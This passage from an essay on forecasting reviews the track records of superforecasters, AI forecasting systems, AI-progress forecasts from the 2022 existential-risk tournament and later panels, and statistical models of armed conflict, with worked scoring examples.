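| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Forecasters in rival programmes | About 10% of the project's advantage |
| Training | No training | About 10% |
| Teams or prediction markets | Working alone | About 10% |
| Better statistical aggregation | A plain average | 35% |

The project's best method, with everything combined, beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%. It was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, though that figure is hard to judge without the base rates.

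### Combining forecasts

The largest gain in the table came from the statistical methods used to combine people's forecasts. The project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the combined probability away from 50% (*extremizing*).

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, which average 70%. If all three have read the same reports and differ only by random error, 70% is probably about right. But if each began at 50% and then found a different, independent piece of evidence, the average is too close to 50%, because each forecast leaves out the evidence the other two people found. Their odds are 1.5 to 1, 2.33 to 1 and 4 to 1. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply these odds to get 14 to 1, or about 93%.

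Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. One common formula for extremizing an average *p* is

extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where *a* sets the strength of the push. At *a* = 1 nothing changes, and at *a* = 2 an average of 70% becomes 84%. Whether this helps depends on how often such events happen. If events with an average forecast of 70% in fact happen 85% of the time, extremizing to 84% lowers the expected Brier score (on the usual scale from 0 to 1) from 0.15 to 0.13. If they happen 70% of the time, it raises the score from 0.21 to 0.23. The break-even point is about 77%.

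Extremizing helps when a group's average forecasts are underconfident, which is most likely when its members know different things. A team that has already shared its evidence should need less extremizing. Researchers can estimate how much to extremize from earlier questions if enough of them have been settled.

Extremizing needs more care when events are rare. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and three people with separate evidence each raise it to 30%. Extremizing their average with *a* = 2 gives 16%, because the formula lowers any forecast below 50%. Updating the 10% base rate on all three pieces of evidence instead gives 86%. That calculation assumes that the evidence is independent, which is seldom quite true, but extremizing has still moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Anyone who wants to combine forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way should first ask what base rate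 the forecasters started from.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The often repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. He wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepted messages and other secret data. He did not publish the data behind the figure or name his source.

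The best public evidence on the subject is a slightly different comparison, between the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts and prices on a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran internally. The project did better by roughly the margin that Ignatius reported, but it used its best algorithm to combine its forecasts, and the analysts' market used no such algorithm. The forecasting researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined the claim in 2022 and concluded that much of the gap probably came from the aggregation method. This seems likely, since better aggregation alone produced a 35% improvement within the project.

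The questions may also have favoured outsiders, since IARPA had to choose ones that people without a security clearance could answer. Classified information might help more with questions such as whether a particular government has decided to attack. However, fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by Thomas Scherer, reports that people with classified access forecast no better than outsiders, and that regional experts did no better on their own regions. The evidence supports the claim that trained amateurs' forecasts, when combined well, can match or beat those of professionals on questions like IARPA's, but not that individual superforecasters have a fixed 30% advantage over individual analysts.

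### What the success depended on

The researchers could tell skill from luck only because the tournament included many questions. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. If the tournament had consisted of a few questions like this one, training would have looked harmful.

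The questions were also short, staying open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. As the table above shows, everybody's scores improved as the deadline approached. The project's official score averaged over all the days a question was open, so the tournament partly rewarded prompt attention to news. When participants gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attributed to a failure to update.

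It is less clear how much feedback helped. Mellers and colleagues say that participants benefited from clear feedback in the form of their Brier scores, but in their 2015 paper they list a long delay before feedback on most questions among the conditions that usually lead to poor performance. The later analysis of all four years found that people who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers in the same condition. People who updated their forecasts on a question repeatedly did tend to be more accurate. The scores may have been most useful for helping the organisers choose whom to put on the elite teams. Either way, forecasters can't learn from the outcome of a question about 2040, and organisers can't use it to identify the best forecasters, until 2040. The 10- and 25-year questions from Tetlock's earlier research on experts are a better test of forecasting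 over that kind of range, but there are far fewer of them.

The last condition was a usable base rate. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained participants to mark which of the principles they had learned they used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes and base rates were more accurate than the others, but the lessons about political science showed no such benefit. This is only a correlation, since people may use base rates on the questions where they are easy to find. Base rates would also be easier to find for some AI questions than for others. A forecaster can find past cases for "Will this company release a model by June?" but will struggle to find any for "Will AI take over most research?"

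### Machine forecasters

AI systems can now take the same tests. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly more accurate than assigning 50% to every question. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tracks AI systems' progress with a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. In the first results, on the usual Brier scale, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets, and 0.136 when they could not.

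In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. Failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

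Half of the benchmark's questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed clashes, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Machines had already matched superforecasters on the database questions in May, which is less surprising because machines are well suited to looking up past data and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because they more often concern one-off events.

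Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and had hardly updated, although teamwork and updating were a large part of what made them good. To account for the two-year gap, the institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but it admits that this becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, shows that the human record consists of forecasts that just 39 people made on a single day, and that only 57 of their market questions have been settled.

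A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also raised the possibility that systems copy market prices. Many systems have access to a market's price when they make their forecast, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. The superforecasters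 scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Dominus's headline figure is starker, with 442 of 527 entries doing significantly worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beating it. This slightly overstates the case, because the benchmark scores entries against the price on the day the forecast is due, which is ten days fresher than the one displayed. Even an exact copy of the displayed price would fall short. The superforecasters had also seen the older price, and after a correction for the number of tests, they didn't demonstrably beat the fresher one either. Copying therefore weakens both the claim that machines show independent judgment and the human benchmark. A high correlation with the market also can't prove that a system copied, because good forecasters should often agree.

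Live competitions avoid the problem of an old human baseline. In four quarters up to mid-2025, Metaculus set a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. The professionals led every time, although chance could explain their lead in one quarter, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of individual bots on the Metaculus leaderboard. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to the public. Hindustan Times notes that the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards staying closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news on every question every day. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such wins as more like exhibition results than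 strict head-to-head tests.

The institute has announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. These will replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects them to have the same flaw unless the human forecasters can work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. A fair test would let both sides forecast as they normally do, on the same questions and over the same months.

Even if machines pass such a test, the most certain change is a lower price. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. Governments could then get probabilities for hundreds of small questions that nobody would pay a human team to answer. Researchers could also rerun a system on past questions with different instructions, which they can't do with people who remember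 what happened. They would have to use a model whose training data ends before the events, since instructing a model to ignore later information in its training data works poorly.

Cheap forecasts may also help with policy questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and continue playing. They can then check forecasts of that decision's effects, which they can almost never do with a real government.

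Parity between machines and human forecasters would change much less for distant or unprecedented events, because the humans' own record comes mostly from questions that closed within a few months. Machines also do well largely because they find and use base rates faster than people can. In the Metaculus Cup, one company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another, to learn the Pope's travel plans. That kind of research can settle a question about next month's election, but an agent has no past transitions to advanced AI to look up.

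## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

Many predictions about smaller steps in AI have already come due. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argued that AI experts might have some ability to predict progress, despite the poor record of political experts. It cited regular long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and similar trends in AI's performance at games and computer vision. It also noted that the researchers expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

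A 2022 tournament is a more direct test of whether skill at forecasting world politics carries over to AI, because superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many smaller developments in the same fields. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. A summary of the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers, but its table of answers about AI risk includes 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

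The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions was associated with particular beliefs about long-range risks. Over four stages, participants worked with teams to refine their own forecasts and written reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasons. For dates after 2030, it used intersubjective scoring, which rewarded people for correctly predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Only short-range questions, which the institute could score against events, have resolved so far.

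Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the experts. Some participants blamed the format in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One said that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that most replies took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These complaints matter for the AI questions because superforecasters could benefit from the specialists' knowledge only if the specialists shared it.

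Superforecasters also lost one of their main advantages in the tournament, which is that they update their forecasts often. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last AI outcome the institute reports came almost 33 months after those changes.

### The AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* names four AI outcomes. Three were language models' best scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth, in July 2025, was an AI system's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group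 gave to each outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad, the experts' Brier score was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. These scores are close, even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. The logarithmic score shows the difference better, at 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters.

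The figures for the other three tests are harder to interpret because the outcome was a score rather than a yes or no. If each percentage is the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions. By that standard, the experts made no error on QuALITY, while the superforecasters made a large one on MMLU.

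Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which forecasters also underestimated AI progress. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and the actual results fell at the far upper end of the ranges that both AI experts and superforecasters had considered. MATH was one of Steinhardt's benchmarks too, so the two studies partly measure the same forecasting error.

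### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Although the superforecasters did poorly on AI, they were about as accurate across all 38 questions as experts who answered questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and chance could explain the gap.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation,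 but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Tetlock's first study of political experts had a similar result.

On climate technology, participants made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes a year, respectively, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

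In both examples the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, as they had with AI, but this time it made them less accurate. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field. That tendency would make them look well informed in any field that did progress rapidly.

The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, including the risk of extinction. One possible reason is that the two sides made similar short-range forecasts, so the results give little evidence about which side is right about the long term. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, although AI specialists expected some capabilities slightly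 sooner. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

### How much four outcomes can show

Four AI outcomes would be a small sample even if they had nothing to do with one another. These four probably had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. When the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

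n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For four questions, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but the tournament's evidence about AI probably amounts to one or two independent surprises.

The correlation between the outcomes also affects how badly the forecasts failed. Suppose one person had held the superforecasters' four probabilities. If the outcomes were independent, she would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and seeing them all happen would be overwhelming evidence that her view of AI was wrong. If a single burst of progress would have produced all of them, the chance could be as high as the 2.3% she gave the least likely one, or about 1 in 43. The same calculation for the experts gives between 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

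An event with a 1 in 12 chance is not very surprising, so the experts could plausibly have been unlucky. Bad luck could also explain the superforecasters' result, though they would have to have been unluckier than the experts.

### The expert panel

More recent forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and surveys its members roughly once a month. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

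In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question for 2026 will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, whatever models score on later sets of problems.

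A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Chance matters a good deal on such a short test. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and companies release many models. This makes the panel's error less dramatic, though forecasters who predict the best score of any model should allow for the chance that one model gets lucky.

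In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 80% of the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the measurements. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

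On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This new record already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only 18 minutes below the median expert's. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, whereas the published record had doubled in less than three weeks. Those three weeks are weak evidence of the underlying pace, since the record jumps whenever METR publishes a new result.

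Neither question formally resolves until the end of 2026. Because a record can only go up, a forecast can be shown to be too low in May, but not too high until December. Checking questions of this kind before they resolve can therefore reveal only underestimates. The panel also forecast junior hiring at technology companies and the growth of data centres, and these questions might turn out differently.

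### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Some people who expected faster progress have instead overestimated it. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later revised. At that pace, a development that the scenario places a year ahead would take about 18 months.

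This grade is not comparable with a Brier score, because a scenario describes one path and gives no probabilities for the others. A reader can measure how far events departed from the scenario, but not whether its writers were overconfident. The writers also graded themselves, and their single figure for the pace depends on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, gave forecasts that are easier to check. On 13 December 2024 she answered a survey by the organisation Sage about the coming year. The survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk categories OpenAI uses to judge its models, one about the revenue of AI companies and one about public concern over AI.

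In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where the best score had been about 2%. About a week after she made her forecasts, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. She did well at forecasting OpenAI's risk categories and slightly overestimated public concern.

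Cotra's largest error was about revenue. She expected the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (December's revenue multiplied by 12) to rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion. According to Sage, it reached $30.5 billion. Cotra suspects that the starting figure was wrong, because a friend who looked into it arrived at about $6.4 billion. She had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected, a factor of about 3.8, so starting from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $24 billion. If the friend's figure is right, the starting figure accounts for about 60% of her error in terms of ratios, and faster growth than she expected accounts for the rest.

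Cotra overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated AI's practical usefulness, which she notes is the reverse of what people usually assume forecasters do. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but it depends on what customers will pay for. Her result is a reason not to judge forecasts of AI's economic effects by benchmark scores, since the same person can be too optimistic about the scores and too pessimistic about the effects in the same year.

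Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 will also test her calibration. Her median forecast for the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also lists five tasks that she is about 80% sure AI will be able to do, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that she is about 80% sure it won't, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. If she is well calibrated, she should get about eight of the ten right, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time if the tasks were independent. Some of the tasks will be difficult to test, and for those she plans to rely on the judgment of friends who know the technology well.

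### Why the forecasts missed

Limited knowledge of AI may explain why the superforecasters of 2022 did worse than the specialists, but it doesn't explain why both groups underestimated progress. The specialists gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes, which is consistent with knowledge of the subject helping. But they still gave low probabilities to most of those outcomes, and the experts in Steinhardt's experiment had also underestimated progress.

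The experts might also have scored better because of who chose to take part. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another unusual group, in which half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for no more than five years. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to volunteer, a group of AI experts will score well in a fast year even if its members know nothing useful that others don't.

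The four outcomes in the tournament can't distinguish forecasters who understand AI from those who are just optimistic about it, because AI did better than most participants expected on all four. A fair test of knowledge would include questions on which progress turned out to be slow. Forecasters who understand AI should give higher probabilities to the advances that happen than to those that don't, while those who are just optimistic will give high probabilities to both. Researchers could also give a thorough briefing on AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters, then compare the two halves' forecasts.

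The panel's results suggest that generalists can catch up with experts. By spring 2026, its superforecasters were predicting a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year than the experts were. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from earlier errors or overcorrected for them.

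Reliance on slow past trends explains more of the errors, because it could have affected both experts and superforecasters. Extending recent trends worked well across the tournament's 38 questions, but it leads to underestimates when progress speeds up. Cotra's revenue forecast may be an example. She assumed growth in line with the three- to fourfold annual increase she had heard about from other sources, but actual growth was higher, even measured from the larger starting figure.

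The remedy depends on whether forecasters trusted the trends in AI too much or too little. To find out, researchers would have to score the trend rule on the AI questions alone. If the rule's forecasts were also too low, progress had accelerated with little sign of it in past data. If they were close to the outcomes, the data had pointed to rapid progress and forecasters gave it too little weight. Some questions have no trend to follow. FrontierMath was less than two months old when its best score jumped, and winning gold at the olympiad was a single event that forecasters had to predict from other evidence.

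Bad luck may still explain the tournament's errors, since one unexpected burst of progress could have spoiled all four forecasts. If luck were the whole explanation, later errors should go in both directions regardless of who made them. Instead, their direction has varied with the forecaster. *AI 2027* and Cotra's benchmark forecasts, which came from people who take rapid progress seriously, were too high, while the panel's medians look too low. This suggests that people's general expectations about the pace of AI shape their errors. The comparison is weak, though, because the groups answered different questions in different months, and any overestimates by the panel can't have shown up yet.

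Most forecasters probably gave too much weight to slower progress in the past, superforecasters somewhat more than specialists. Their error also probably looked larger than it was because the AI outcomes of 2022 to 2025 shared a cause. A better test would put the same questions to both groups at the same time, cover parts of AI that don't all depend on language models, and repeat this over several years. Sarma and colleagues propose similar tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. With new outcomes every year, one surprise would not dominate the results.

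The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. They include questions on labour-force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services, so they will test forecasts about the economy as well as about AI's benchmark scores.

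## Statistical models of armed conflict

The 2022 tournament has so far produced four resolved outcomes about AI, while the record of armed conflict is much longer. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2026), Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues tuned a conflict model on about 4.4 million observations from Africa and the Middle East. Models like theirs indicate how well statistical forecasting can work with plentiful data, and which problems more data have not solved.

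### How researchers build a conflict model

A conflict model starts with a record of past fighting. Many researchers use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff use news reports and other sources to record the date, place and best estimate of deaths for each deadly event. Its *state-based conflict* category covers fighting in which at least one side is a government. The record has gaps because reporters can't reach every battle and editors don't publish everything they hear about. Mittermaier and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell how much violence goes unreported.

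The researchers then choose a unit, such as the country-month, which is one country in one month (for example, Mali in March 2019). The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project based in Uppsala and Oslo, also uses the cells of a map grid, each about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. Smaller units allow more precise warnings, but a smaller share of them contain the event. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months have no deaths from state-based conflict. In the grid data that Mittermaier and colleagues used, more than 99.6% of cell-months have none.

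For its latest contest, VIEWS offered entrants 123 country-level predictors, covering past conflict, politics, the economy, population and the environment. Past conflict is usually the most useful predictor.

Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, show how a model can turn these data into a forecast. They put every country-month into one of four states:

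- *Peaceful*: nobody died in fighting this month or last month.
- *Escalation*: people died this month but not last month.
- *War*: people died in both months.
- *De-escalation*: people died last month but not this month.

The model uses past cases to estimate how likely a country with given predictor values is to move from one state to another, and how many people die in months with fighting. Both estimates come from random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, each grown from a different sample of the data. The researchers then simulate the country's future month by month, many times. If people die in March in 70 of 1,000 simulations, the forecast chance of deaths in March is 7%.

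The last step is an out-of-sample test. Researchers have to split the data by date, because if they held back random months, the model could train on May and July 2013 in Syria, which would make June easy to predict. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, describes a stricter split. He chose his model's settings by training it on data up to 2012 and testing it on 2013 to 2015. For the final evaluation, he trained it on data up to 2015 and tested it on 2016 to 2018, which he had not used to choose the settings.

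### Scoring a forecast of deaths

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions, but the latest VIEWS contest asked for the number of deaths. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 possible tolls for each place and month, which together make up a probability distribution. The contest's main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), applies the Brier score to every possible toll *x* and adds up the results:

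CRPS = Σ (F(x) − A(x))², summed over x = 0, 1, 2, ...

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, and A(x) is 1 if the actual toll was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual toll.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the score with two forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
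| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of 0 deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of 0 deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

The second forecast is better if half of such months turn out deadly, with an average of 30 against 41.41 for the first, but the first is better if only one in ten does, with an average of 9.09 against 30.

A second measure, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability given to the correct range of deaths, such as 0, 1–2 or 101–250. It ignores how far off the rest of the forecast was, so the two scores can rate the same model very differently. One team's model gave some probability to such implausibly high death tolls that its CRPS was about 9.5 million, while most competitors scored around 50. On the logarithmic score, the same model finished slightly ahead of the one that came fourth on the CRPS.

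### The track record

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, produced the best-known early model. Goldstone and colleagues described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They studied outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars and collapses of democracy. Their model used only four predictors: the type of political regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy two years in advance.

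Goldstone and colleagues compared each outbreak of instability with a small number of stable countries, so outbreaks were much more common in their sample than in the real world. A government that used the model to watch every country would therefore get many more false alarms for each correct warning than the study did.

Another way to test a model is to publish its forecasts and wait. In 2011, Håvard Hegre and several co-authors forecast the risk of internal armed conflict in countries around the world up to 2050. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021), Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk checked the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 and found that they had distinguished well between countries with conflict and those without. The global trend, however, moved away from the long-range forecast. The model predicted that the share of countries with internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to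 7% in 2050, but the number of conflicts rose in the 2010s.

The VIEWS contest is a broader test because many teams worked on the same task. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), 13 teams entered 23 models, while Hegre and colleagues count 24 contributions. In June 2024 the teams submitted forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also made retrospective forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before. These are a weaker test, because the researchers already knew about most of the wars when they designed their models.

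Randahl and Vegelius, who were competing themselves, published the retrospective scores for 16 country-level models. The table compares these with four simple benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it forecasts | CRPS | Models that beat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past 12 months | Each of the country's last 12 monthly tolls, with equal probability | 49.36 | 6 of 16 |
| Past 20 years | Monthly tolls drawn at random from all countries | 56.17 | 10 of 16 |
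| Zero deaths | No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 10 of 16 |
| Last value | The latest monthly toll, with some random variation | 158.16 | 13 of 16 |

The last-value rule did worst because it projects one exceptionally bloody month across the whole year. Repeating the past 12 months was much harder to beat. The best model, ShapeFinder, scored 44.86, an improvement of about 9%. The organisers added the 12-month benchmark later, on the scoring committee's advice, so the teams had not been told about it at the start. Without that benchmark, the models would have looked more impressive.

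The contest also had a third score, which rated ranges meant to contain the actual toll 90% of the time. Only two models beat all four benchmarks on all three scores: the one by Randahl and Vegelius, and ConflictForecast, which combines data on past conflict with topics from a large collection of news articles.

Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models beat nearly every benchmark on the grid in every year from 2018 to 2023. They also say that VIEWS ranked their models first on the grid for July 2024 to June 2025, using forecasts made before the outcomes were known. In the retrospective tests, their main model beat the best benchmark on the CRPS by between 4% and 10% in four of the six years, but by less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022, by far the deadliest of the six.

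The small lead in those two years is partly due to how the score works. A few extreme months account for most of the average, and neither the models nor the benchmarks came close to forecasting them. Mittermaier and colleagues argue, with support from their simulations, that small differences in the average can reflect sizable differences in quality, because nearly all cells are peaceful and easy to forecast. Still, the better model would have been little help in predicting where most of the deaths in 2022 would occur.

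### Why onset is harder than continuation

Simple rules, such as predicting no change, do well because most wars under way this month will still be under way next month. Conflict onset, the start of fighting in a place that was at peace, is harder to predict, and a rule that predicts no change misses every case of it.

In the previous VIEWS contest, which was about changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than this rule. Hegre and colleagues write that even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. A model can also score well on average without being able to predict outbreaks, as happened in the later contest. One team, Bodentien and Rüter, forecast each country's deaths using only that country's past deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) point out in a preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that such a model cannot, by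 construction, predict an outbreak. The team's model still tied for second place among the 16 models on the logarithmic score.

The onset of armed conflict is hard to predict, partly because onsets are rare and partly because the most useful predictor, past deaths from fighting, is missing. Past deaths are a good guide to a war in its third year, but a country that has been at peace for decades has no such deaths to base a forecast on.

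If conflict begins in 100 of 10,000 country-months, a model that predicts 80% of those onsets and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months will give 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones. Only 7.5% of its warnings will be right. The table shows the results of the same two rates for more and less common events, based on the shares of country-months and cell-months with deaths in the VIEWS data.

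| Event | Cases in 10,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any deaths in a country-month | 1,300 | 1,040 | 870 | 54% |
| An onset in a country-month | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Any deaths in a cell-month | 40 | 32 | 996 | 3% |

The model separates cases equally well in every row, but a smaller share of its warnings are correct when the event is rarer. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half of its onset warnings to be correct.

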